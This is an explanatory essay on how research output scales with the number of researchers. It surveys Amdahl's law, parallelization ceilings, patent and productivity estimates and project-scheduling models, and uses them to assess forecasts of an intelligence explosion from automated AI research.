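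It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate λ because computing grew along with the workforce. Suppose that α is 0.5 and the true λ is 0.6. If the workforce doubles while computing stays fixed, progress rises as though λ were 0.3. If computing also doubles, λ appears to be 0.8, and if computing quadruples, it appears to be 1.3. The data on AI research come from years when computing grew very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that estimates of r from those years may treat gains that extra computing produced or made possible as the result of better software. Anyone using an estimate of λ therefore has to check whether computers and laboratories grew along with the number of researchers.

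## Does the exchange rate change as the workforce grows?

If λ were constant, a large enough team could complete any advance in ten minutes. Suppose a team of 100 needs a year for some advance. A year contains about 52,600 ten-minute periods, so the team would have to work 52,600 times as fast. At λ = 0.6, the basic formula implies that this would require about 74 million times as many people, or 7.4 billion, which is most of the world's population. But even a team of that size could not finish in ten minutes if the advance depended on an experiment that takes an hour.

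The formula can still be a good approximation over a limited range of workforce sizes, as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve. But each value of λ, and the exchange rate derived from it, then applies only to a particular range.

### Local and average exponents

The local exponent is the value of λ for a small change in the present workforce. The average exponent is the single value that gives the right total for a large increase, such as from 1 researcher to 1,000. The basic formula makes no distinction between them. Under Amdahl's law, which limits how much a team can speed up a job of fixed size, they differ widely. If a share p of the job is divisible, the local exponent for a team of N is

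p ÷ (N(1 − p) + p)

This is the fraction of the project's duration that the team spends on divisible work, the only part that extra people can shorten. With p = 0.95, a lone researcher spends 95% of the time on divisible work. A team of 1,000 finishes it so quickly that it takes up only 2% of the project's time.

| Researchers | Speed compared with one researcher | Local exponent | Researchers needed to match this team at double speed |
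|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1 | 0.95 | about 2 |
| 10 | × 6.9 | 0.66 | 42 |
| 100 | × 16.8 | 0.16 | no number is enough |
| 1,000 | × 19.6 | 0.02 | no number is enough |

Going from 1 researcher to 1,000 makes the job about 19.6 times faster, which is an average exponent of 0.43 (1,000^0.43 ≈ 19.6). The next tenfold increase, to 10,000 researchers, makes it only 1.7% faster, whereas an exponent of 0.43 would predict 2.7 times the speed.

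The exchange rate changes just as much. An exponent of 0.43 implies that doubling a team's speed is worth having 5 times as many people, which is about right for a team of 11. But a team of 19 already works 10 times as fast as one person, and no team can quite reach 20 times, so adding people can't match doubling its speed. The local exponent isn't a safe guide to large changes either. At 10 researchers it is 0.66, which implies that 29 people could match the team at double speed, but it would take 42.

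These numbers only illustrate how far the two exponents can differ, because real research is not a single job with a known divisible share. The distinction matters when reading published values such as Greenblatt and Lifland's 0.3, which is an average exponent because it covers growth from 4,000 staff to 200,000. If returns diminish over that range, the first few thousand extra people add more than 0.3 implies and the last few thousand add less.

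### The most divisible work first

A growing workforce also changes which tasks are left to do. A drug company with ten chemists might have them all test compounds, a job hundreds could share. Once every compound has its own chemist, new recruits can only help with the clinical trial, where patients need two years of follow-up however many people monitor them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this argument to AI researchers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and credit Trammell with the point. A fast-growing population of AI researchers could do the more divisible tasks first, so that each addition to it would find less divisible work than the last. Eventually extra researchers would have almost nothing useful to do, and progress would wait for experiments that must run one after another. They model this by replacing the power of N with a logarithm:

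g = θ × ln(N)

Here N is research effort, in units that make the local exponent 0.75 today. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.7 times today's rate of progress, so the first raises the rate to 2.7 times its present level and the second to 4.5 times.

Using a logarithm instead of a constant λ nearly removes the margin in MacAskill and Moorhouse's main forecast, a century of technological progress within a decade. With a constant λ of 0.75, they calculated that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and even their conservative scenario has it growing ten million-fold. With the logarithm, that ten million-fold increase raises productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, compared with the 15% required for the forecast. They concede that the case no longer seems clear, especially because this version leaves out the growing difficulty of later discoveries.

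The logarithm also makes the exchange rate depend on the size of the workforce. At today's level of effort, doubling researchers' speed has the same effect as having 3.8 times as many researchers. After a ten-million-fold increase in effort, it would have the same effect as having 38 million times as many.

Small increases in the workforce would not show whether the logarithm or the constant exponent is right. The table compares both with Amdahl's law. All three start from a local exponent of 0.75 and leave out the growing difficulty of research.

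| Increase in researchers | Constant λ | Logarithm | Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | × 1.074 | × 1.071 | × 1.073 |
| 2 times | × 1.68 | × 1.52 | × 1.60 |
| 10 times | × 5.6 | × 2.7 | × 3.1 |
| 1,000 times | × 178 | × 6.2 | × 4.0 |
| 10 million times | × 178,000 | × 13 | × 4.0 |

Even a long historical record does not settle the matter. Research on computer chips grew more than eighteenfold, but technology advanced at the same time. If each researcher contributes less than before, the cause may be a falling λ or the growing difficulty of the problems, and a model with a constant λ will count the whole decline as growing difficulty. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that economists have validated such models only against growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, could bring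 growth of 10% a year or more.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam objects to forecasts that assume an exponent and extend it to enormous numbers of AI agents. He reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software progress about 2.6 times as fast. That implies an exponent of about 1.4, so a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress some 14,000 times as fast. Naam reads the limited evidence on large teams of agents as showing logarithmic returns or worse on hard problems. Logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain an explosion if each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last. The research required would then grow exponentially, while each doubling of the workforce would add only a fixed amount to the pace of research.

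### A ceiling that technology can raise

Trammell builds the limit into the growth model. The engineers in his robot factory need several rounds of tests. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers. He calls such tools parallelization technology, meaning anything that helps people divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

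Let R be the raw research input, such as the number of researchers, and let P be the largest input that current parallelization technology can put to use. The effective input is then whichever is smaller:

effective input = min(R, P)

If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and the ceiling P is 300, it progresses as though it had 300. Hiring another 1,000 adds nothing, but a tool that doubles P doubles the effective input. The usual exchange rate applies only below the ceiling, because above it no number of extra researchers can make up for a loss of speed.

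Better tools, including better robots, might one day raise the ceiling by letting engineers redesign and rebuild the factory much faster. But raising P is itself a research problem, and the same limits apply to it.

The ceiling matters most when AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. In the conventional model, better software then supplies more researchers, and growth accelerates only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. In that case, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, software efficiency would become infinite at a finite date. Economists call this a singularity, though in practice some limit outside the model would prevent it.

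Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, the ceiling never holds research back and the conventional result stands.
2. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

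A simplified version with the letters used earlier shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose that R doubles whenever the level of technology, A, doubles, and that P grows in proportion to A^γ. Computing for experiments stays fixed, so the research input has the exponent λ × α. Once the ceiling binds, the growth rate is proportional to

A^(γλα − β)

Growth accelerates only if γ is greater than β ÷ (λα), which equals 1 ÷ r. At Forethought's median values, r is 1.2 and the threshold is about 0.83. If γ is 1 or more, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 3.5%. At γ = 0.9, which belongs to the second case, each doubling raises it by 1.4%. At the threshold the growth rate stays constant, and at γ = 0.5 it falls by nearly 7% with each doubling.

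If the first doubling takes a month and the ceiling starts to bind immediately, the singularity would come after about 29 months if γ is 1 and after about 73 months if γ is 0.9. So when r is only slightly above 1, a small lag in parallelization technology can prevent an explosion. If r were 5, as it is for chips, γ would have to fall below 0.2 to prevent one.

Past growth can't reveal a ceiling that research has not yet reached. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains the conventional method, which derives the returns to research from how fast algorithms improved and how fast research effort grew. Effort combines human researchers, computing for experiments and computing to run AI systems for research, each weighted by its share of spending. If a workforce grew from 100 to 1,000 over the period measured, the record would look the same whether the ceiling was 2,000 or 2 billion.

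Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers and other inputs has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, estimates of r from past growth can rule out an explosion on fixed inputs but cannot establish one on their own. His model rules one out, as the conventional model does, when algorithms have improved more slowly than research input has grown. When they have improved faster, whether an explosion follows also depends on P. His reading of history is a judgement rather than a measurement, though, and if the ceiling did sometimes bind, the historical estimates already include part of its effect.

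Slow growth may also have hidden the problem. Over several decades, scientists have had time to adopt new ways of working together as their numbers grew, so a historical λ may describe larger workforces with better tools. If the number of AI researchers increased suddenly, they would at first have only the existing tools.

### How far away is the limit?

Gustafson replied to Amdahl that a larger team can take on a larger job. In *Scalable Problems and Memory Bounded Speedup*, Sun and Ni (1992) compare three measures of parallel computers' speed-up, one for a problem of fixed size and two that let the problem grow. Suppose a team spends 5% of each year on steps that must be done in sequence and 95% on work it can share out, and always takes on enough work to fill the year. With 1,000 people, it does 950 times as much as one person would. On the fixed job in the first table, the same team was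 only 19.6 times as fast as one person.

However, all the extra work is work that can be divided among researchers. A thousand astronomers may be able to map nearly a thousand times as much sky as one could, but this speeds up cosmology in proportion only if a shortage of maps was holding it back.

Researchers can also move into new fields, much as a larger workforce widens the range of products in Young's growth model. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the slowest fields don't determine the rate of overall progress, since mathematics, computer science and computational biology might together supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. They add that a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, so averaging the fields' rates of progress doesn't give the growth of overall productivity. Moving into new fields helps little when everyone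 has a single goal, such as better AI software.

Surplus researchers could instead work on reducing the number of steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing the most useful experiments. The systems could also reuse old data, and in fields such as materials science and robotics they could often replace physical experiments with simulations. In Trammell's model, these methods raise P.

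But they cannot raise it without limit, because researchers can't try everything at once. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to use the results of some experiments to choose the next ones.

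Trammell allows that the ceiling could be much higher for AI researchers than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of education, so switching from human to AI researchers might raise P in one large jump. A population that kept growing fast enough could still reach the new ceiling later. Each AI researcher could also become more capable, even if only a limited number are useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. If so, better researchers would bring gains that a count of researchers misses.

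*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a different ceiling, which comes from tasks that only humans can do. Let L be human labour, a the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with σ below 1. Even with unlimited computing, research capacity cannot exceed

L ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, this ceiling is 100 times L when AI can do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times L when it can do 99%. The ceiling rises without limit as that share approaches 100%. Trammell's ceiling would remain even if AI could do every task, because AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments and for each other's results.

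*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and finds a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. But automating a task does not make it divisible among parallel workers, so the result survives Trammell's objection only if parallelization technology also keeps up. Trammell considers the rate at which that technology improves an important question that researchers have barely studied. He proposes measuring how progress on a fixed problem changes as the number of AI agents grows.

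## What do patent and productivity statistics say?

Economists have tried to estimate λ by comparing past research inputs, usually spending on research and development (R&D) or the number of researchers, with outputs such as patents or total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The estimates range from about 0.1 to more than 1. Much of the spread arises because, in the data, the number of researchers rarely changes while everything else stays the same.

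### Why steady growth reveals r but not λ

As with computer chips, a long record of steady growth in a whole economy is enough to estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, but not λ itself. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, report that American TFP grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%, which puts r at about 0.27. That history is consistent with both a λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 and a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.83.

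A sudden change in the number of researchers would tell the two pairs apart. Suppose the United States had doubled its researchers overnight and the research workforce had then kept growing at its usual rate. TFP growth would have jumped to 2.8% a year with the first pair and to 2.0% with the second. With either pair, the extra growth would fade as further progress got harder, and TFP would settle about 21% above its old path, because the final gain depends only on r. But λ affects how quickly the gain arrives, so reaching 10% above the old path would take about 10 years with the first pair and about 24 years with the second.

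The American record contains no such jump. Research input and TFP rose together closely, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 yearly observations about as useful as 3 for estimating λ and β separately. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, which includes 0, the value at which extra research would have no effect on TFP. The same data give an estimate for r of about 0.25, which is fairly precise as long as λ is positive.

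Some well-known results depend on an assumed λ. In the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divide TFP growth by the effective number of researchers and find that this ratio has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has risen 23-fold. Growing difficulty explains the whole fall only if λ is 1, which Bloom and colleagues assumed when they put β at 3.1 in the published version. If λ were 0.5, the 23-fold rise in researchers would by itself cut progress per researcher by a factor of 4.8, leaving a factor of about 8.5 for growing difficulty. A λ of 0.75 would lower β to about 2.3 and fit the long-run trend just as well.

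Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that such results depend on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. This choice changes β but not λ, because λ compares what a larger and a smaller workforce would achieve from the same starting point. On a chip with a million transistors, adding 350,000 rather than 250,000 is 40% more progress by either measure.

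### Comparing countries and firms

Comparing countries or firms avoids part of the problem. Firms in the same country can draw on much the same published knowledge in a given year. If one firm expands its research and another doesn't, growing difficulty affects both, so it can't explain why the first firm's patents rise faster.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of the exponent on research. Kortum's 1993 study of American patents gives 0.12 to 0.3, and a 1988 study by Hall and colleagues gives 0.16 to 0.34. Doubling R&D raises the number of patents by 9% at the lowest of these values and by 27% at the highest.

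Other studies estimate the exponent on existing knowledge (Jones's φ, or 1 − β). Porter and Stern (2000) compared the mostly rich countries of the OECD, while Gong and colleagues (2004) used data on the United States and Germany. Abdih and Joutz (2006) looked for a stable long-run relationship between research, new knowledge and the existing stock of knowledge.

| Study | Exponent on research | Exponent on existing knowledge |
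|---|---|---|
| Porter and Stern, direct approach | 0.39 to 0.48 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Porter and Stern, with international spillovers | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Porter and Stern, with regional, language and trade spillovers | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Gong and colleagues | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
| Abdih and Joutz | 0.21 | 1.44 |

Porter and Stern's estimates of λ range from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on how they allow for knowledge from abroad. Abdih and Joutz estimate λ at 0.21 and the exponent on existing knowledge at 1.44, which implies a β of −0.44. Each discovery would then make further progress easier, and even a constant workforce would produce faster and faster growth. Growth has not accelerated in this way, which is a reason to doubt the 0.21 as well, because both estimates come from the same model.

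Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled many such estimates and found an average of around 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others. Estimates are higher in studies that measure research by labour or account for links between countries, and lower in studies that cover only rich countries, so the average combines estimates of several different things.

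### One firm's research and everyone's research

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to census records of nearly all private US employers from 1977 to 2021, then compared each firm with itself in other years and removed changes that affected all firms at once. Because R&D takes time to produce results, they measured each firm's R&D as a stock in which past spending loses 15% of its value each year.

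The estimated elasticity of patents to R&D rose from 0.26 in 1977–81 to 0.48 in 2012–16, so doubling R&D was associated with 20% more patents in the first period and 39% more in the last. The elasticities also rose for citations by other firms and for "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, though the increases were not always statistically significant. R&D surveys cover firms with only about 60% of American patents, so Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis using payrolls instead, first in research laboratories, then in professional services and management, and finally across whole firms. Almost all of these elasticities were also flat or rising.

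Hausman and colleagues (1984) found similar elasticities but the opposite trend. Among 128 public companies, the elasticity was between 0.31 and 0.35, and one version of the analysis implies it fell from 0.48 to 0.34 between the late 1960s and mid-1970s. Fort and colleagues' sample is far larger and more varied, so their trend deserves more weight for recent decades.

Neither study measures λ for the economy as a whole. Fort and colleagues distinguish their firm-level elasticity from the stepping-on-toes effect in total research. A simple formula shows the difference:

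a firm's patents = constant × (its own research)^η × (all firms' research)^κ

The firm-level elasticity is η. Removing changes common to all firms also removes the effect of total research, so the comparison can't measure κ. If every firm doubles its research, patents rise by a factor of 2^(η + κ), so λ is η + κ. η underestimates λ when firms learn from each other's discoveries, because κ is then positive, and overestimates it when they race for the same patents, because κ is then negative. With η at 0.48, λ would be 0.68 if κ were 0.2 and 0.28 if κ were −0.2.

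The effect on patents also depends on whether research grows within existing firms or through new ones. If the number of firms doubles and each does as much research as before, patents rise by a factor of 2^(1 + κ). Without races or learning between firms, patents would double, whereas doubling the research within each firm would add only 39%. A low η may therefore mean that firms run out of good projects in their own line of business while the wider field still has plenty.

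National totals don't give a reliable estimate of λ. Fort and colleagues find that R&D spending, adjusted for consumer prices, grew about 2.9-fold over the period, while patents per dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Patents therefore grew more than fourfold, which would suggest a λ of about 1.4 if nothing else had changed. But new fields such as personal computing and the internet emerged, patenting moved from manufacturing towards services and information, and the rules and habits of patenting may have changed. The firm comparisons remove the effects of such changes if they affected all firms equally.

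*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that the elasticity of TFP with respect to R&D rose sharply in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. This elasticity resembles λ but measures something closer to r, because it describes how much higher a firm's level of productivity is when the firm does more research, whereas λ describes how much faster productivity rises. In Jones's model, a permanent 1% increase in research eventually raises the level of technology by r%.

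Bloom and colleagues' parameters imply that this elasticity is about 0.3, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Bloom and colleagues assumed a λ of 1, which makes doubling researchers' speed worth the same as doubling their number. Anyone who mistook the 0.3 for λ would conclude that doubling their speed is worth having ten times as many.

### Evidence from software

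Software offers better records of progress than the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They measured progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well, and research by the number of tests its developers ran on it each day. Testing and progress were less closely correlated than research and TFP are, which makes λ and β easier to estimate separately. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48.

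This is one of the few cases where the data alone give a fairly precise exponent, but it applies to tests. More tests can come from more developers, more computers or a decision to test each change more thoroughly. If the number of computers grew and the number of developers didn't, 0.39 describes the value of computing for experiments. Developers may also run more tests when a promising idea appears, in which case progress would partly explain the testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside cause of changes in testing that would settle this and found none they trusted.

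For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress and a count of authors. They started from deliberately vague assumptions about λ, with a middle value of 1 and a range from 0.08 to 12.7. Their resulting middle estimates ran from 1.26 for linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, to 2.14 for programs that solve logic problems. The data narrowed the range of plausible values, but the 90% range for computer vision, 0.29 to 6.0, still allows for both severe losses from parallel work and large gains.

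### Which way the errors push

Studies that use spending as their input can underestimate λ. Training a scientist takes years, so some of any extra money raises the pay of existing scientists, as the economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 about American government funding. If doubling spending raises pay by 20%, it buys only 67% more researchers. With a true λ of 0.6, progress then rises by 36%, and someone who assumed that research had doubled along with spending would infer a λ of 0.44.

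Bloom and colleagues allow for this by dividing research spending by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. Fort and colleagues divide by consumer prices instead, because pay may also rise when researchers become more skilled, and dividing by wages would hide that improvement. In national totals, dividing by consumer prices can overstate the growth of research input, which biases λ downwards, while dividing by wages can understate it, which biases λ upwards. The choice matters much less in comparisons between firms, because a price index that is the same for every firm largely cancels out, although pay rises at particular firms remain a problem.

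Counting people instead of money avoids the effect of pay but still biases λ downwards if recruits are less able than existing staff. Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply that while the share of American workers in research tripled between 1960 and 2017, total research ability relative to the size of the workforce rose only about 1.5-fold. Even if progress were proportional to ability, estimating λ from headcount over that period would give about 0.4. A firm that expands by 10% probably lowers its hiring standards far less than this. The corrections for pay and ability also overlap, since less able recruits are usually paid less.

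R&D budgets pay for instruments and materials as well as people, which creates a bias in the opposite direction, as growing computing does in AI research. Suppose people have a weight of 0.8 in research and equipment 0.2, with no parallel losses on equipment. An elasticity of 0.48 for the whole budget then implies that λ is only (0.48 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.35.

Patents are an imperfect measure of progress, and the direction of the error isn't clear. An expanding firm may split one invention into several patents, which biases the estimate of λ upwards, or keep more of its findings secret, which biases it downwards. Some researchers use patents to measure research input instead. Changes in patent law then look like changes in input, and Erdil and colleagues warn that this produces very low estimates of λ.

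The link between patents and productivity has also strengthened. Fort and colleagues find that when a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The later patents seem at least as valuable as the earlier ones, so an increase in trivial patents is unlikely to explain the rising elasticity. But sales per worker can also rise because a firm charges higher prices, and the relationship may partly reflect successful firms patenting more.

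TFP has a different weakness, because much of its growth doesn't come from formal research. Epoch AI attributes about half of American TFP growth to R&D, or roughly 0.4 of the 0.8 percentage points a year since 1988. The rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job. If those sources don't respond to the number of researchers, doubling the researchers at a λ of 0.6 speeds up the research half by 52% but total TFP growth by only 26%, which gives an apparent λ of 0.33.

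The same figures suggest that firms benefit a good deal from research done elsewhere. Public research receives about a quarter of American R&D spending, yet Epoch AI credits it with about as much TFP growth as private research, or about three times as much per dollar. Comparisons between firms leave out benefits that reach all firms alike, so they probably understate what research as a whole achieves.

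A study that compares research with results from the same year also underestimates the returns, because it misses results that arrive later. The underestimate appears small for patents. Hausman and colleagues found a same-year elasticity of 0.35 without earlier years' R&D and 0.31 with five years of it included, so most of the association was immediate. Productivity probably responds more slowly, since firms have to put an invention to use before it saves them anything.

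Waiting longer can also bias the estimate of λ downwards. After the imaginary doubling of American researchers, with λ at 1 and β at 3.65, growth doubles at first and then slows as technology advances. Average growth over 20 years is 48% above the trend, so a study using that average would estimate λ at 0.57. To avoid this error, a study of long periods must account for how far technology has already advanced.

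Firms also tend to spend more on research when they expect it to succeed. A drug company that has just found a promising compound will hire chemists and file patents in the same few years. If we simply compare the two, we attribute all the patents to the hiring, which biases λ upwards. For this reason, Fort and colleagues caution that their estimates aren't causal, though they note that the bias would have to keep growing to explain the rising trend. Random errors in the research data bias λ downwards, because they weaken the measured relationship between research and patents.

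Economists can deal with both problems by using only changes in research with an outside cause. Sequeira and Neves found higher estimates in studies that do this, which suggests that errors in the data lower other estimates more than firms' good judgement about when to spend raises them. The studies also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

Research grants can provide an outside cause of changes in R&D if luck or a fixed cut-off decides who gets them. Fort and colleagues cite two studies that use outside changes in R&D funding, Howell (2017) and Myers and Lanahan (2022). This method removes the bias from firms' expectations, but grant winners may hire from other firms. If a firm uses its grant to hire ten scientists, six of them from rivals, the country gains only four researchers. The firm's extra patents then overstate the national gain, and an estimate of λ for the country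 would have to subtract the rivals' losses.

### What range survives

Most estimates from firms and countries lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and more of the known errors bias them downwards than upwards. Correcting for pay alone, with the figures used above, would raise 0.2 to about 0.27 and 0.48 to about 0.65. Allowing for ability, learning between firms and random errors would raise them further, while allowing for equipment, patent races and firms' expectations would lower them. Nobody has made all these corrections on a single dataset. A range of about 0.2 to 0.8 is a reasonable judgement, with little evidence favouring the middle. A value near 1 is still possible, because the national TFP data can't exclude it and the benefits firms get from each other's research may be large.

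Even this range leaves it very uncertain how many more researchers would match a given gain in speed. Doubling researchers' speed has the same effect as having 2.4 times as many of them if λ is 0.8, and 32 times as many if λ is 0.2.

The range also applies only to modest changes in human research. American research input grew by about 5% a year after 1948, and the firm-level estimates come from ordinary changes in companies' budgets. No country in these studies suddenly had 30 times as many researchers. The estimates are therefore local exponents, and the average exponent over so large an increase could be much lower.

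## What happens when a project is given more people to finish sooner?

Projects with a fixed goal provide the closest thing to a direct measurement of λ. If a larger team builds the same aircraft in half the time, it has made progress twice as fast. The growing difficulty of research distorts estimates from national statistics, but it doesn't distort this comparison, because both teams start from the same technology and have the same goal.

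The change in the total amount of work then gives λ. Suppose 10 people need 12 months for a project, which is 120 person-months of work. If 20 people can finish it in six months, the total is still 120 and λ is 1. If finishing in six months takes 40 people, the total rises to 240 and λ is 0.5, because four times the staff go twice as fast. In general, if the total work is proportional to 1 ÷ time^k, then

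λ = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Nobody builds the same aircraft twice with teams of different sizes, so the evidence comes from models of imaginary projects and from comparisons between projects that differ in more than team size.

### Running several approaches at once

A developer with people to spare can have them work on rival designs. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models how many competing projects the US Air Force should pay for. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example from a later article by Nelson, the development of a new fighter aircraft.

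Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor, with a 40% chance that it is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The developer finishes only one aircraft and chooses a good design if there is one. With n prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6^n.

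| Prototypes built at the same time | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

A second prototype saves money as well as time, because the developer is much less likely to be stuck with a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Adding prototypes can't bring the time below 40 months, since even a good design takes 20 months to test and 20 to finish. A developer who did everything twice as fast would need 29 months with a single prototype.

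Monthly spending is a rough measure of how many people are at work. Going from one prototype to two raises monthly spending by 12% and makes the project 14% faster, so the exponent is slightly above 1. Going from two to five raises spending by 42% but speed by only 20%, which implies an exponent of about 0.5.

The developer in this example drops every rival design after the tests, because finishing a second good design would cost another $50 million and save no time. RAND's summary of Nelson's study recommends parallel projects mainly for the early, cheap stages of development. They are most useful when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) similarly describes keeping two or more approaches going until the choice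 between them is clear.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The developer could build one prototype, then a second only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor too. The expected cost then falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building all three at once offers the same 78% chance of a good design. It raises monthly spending by 60% and makes the project 41% faster, so λ is about 0.74. Some of the extra spending goes to prototypes that turn out to be unnecessary.

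That loss is larger when most approaches fail. In a 1966 paper, Scherer considered approaches that each have a 5% chance of success and a developer who wants a 95% chance that at least one works. With six periods available, the cheapest plan is to try 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 approaches, stopping after the first success. On average, this takes 2.9 periods and uses 23 approaches. Trying all 60 at once takes one period. The developer therefore needs about 7.6 times as many people at work to go 2.9 times as fast, which puts λ at about 0.53.

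Both calculations leave out learning from failures, which would favour work in sequence and so lower λ. But Scherer finds that the case for parallel work is stronger if teams working at the same time can learn from each other.

In another of Scherer's calculations, each trial has a 1% chance of success. Running the trials in two yearly rounds instead of all in one year raises the expected profit substantially, even though success comes later on average. A third and fourth round add little. A laboratory that worked twice as fast could fit two rounds into the first year and avoid the delay.

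Once a project is moving at a reasonable pace, speeding it up further usually costs extra. But General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer takes him to have been thinking of overheads, which have to be paid for longer when a project is slow. Schriever could be right about a project that has been dragging on.

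### Adding people to a late project

Brooks's law comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on managing software projects. As *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) words it, "adding people to a late software project will delay the project even further." Newcomers need time to learn the project, and the people who teach them have less time for their own work. Someone also has to redivide the tasks, and a larger team has more communication to keep up with.

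Training new people can be enough to delay a project. Suppose a team of 10 hires five people who spend two months learning, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team does the work of 7.5 people during those two months and of 15 afterwards. If the project had four months to go, it now finishes about ten days early. If it had two months to go, it finishes about ten days late. Hiring saves time only if more than three months of work remained.

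This example has a λ of 1, because 15 trained people do one and a half times as much work as 10. Brooks's law describes what happens just after a team grows, whereas λ compares teams that have settled in. A late project is therefore poor evidence about λ, though it shows why a sudden increase in staff can disappoint.

Managers may keep making the mistake because they expect too much of large teams. Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012), in *The team scaling fallacy*, argue that people underestimate how much efficiency declines as teams grow. If so, managers' guesses about λ may be too high.

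### The same program sooner, or a larger program

In the 1970s, the software consultant Lawrence Putnam studied several hundred medium and large software projects. Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, gives the resulting formula:

size = C × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

Size is the number of lines of code, effort is the total work in person-years, and time is the length of the project in years. The constant C reflects the technology and methods in use.

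For a program of a given size, effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3) is fixed. Halving the time divides time^(4/3) by 2^(4/3), so effort^(1/3) must rise by the same factor, and effort itself by 2^4, or 16. Doing 16 times the work in half the time takes 32 times the staff. Since 32 times the staff doubles the speed, and 32^0.2 = 2, λ is 0.2.

Putnam applies the formula to a program of about 98,000 lines. Finishing in 2.21 years takes 15.9 person-years of work, or about 7 people on average. Finishing in 1.81 years takes 35.4 person-years, or about 20 people. Almost tripling the staff therefore saves about five months.

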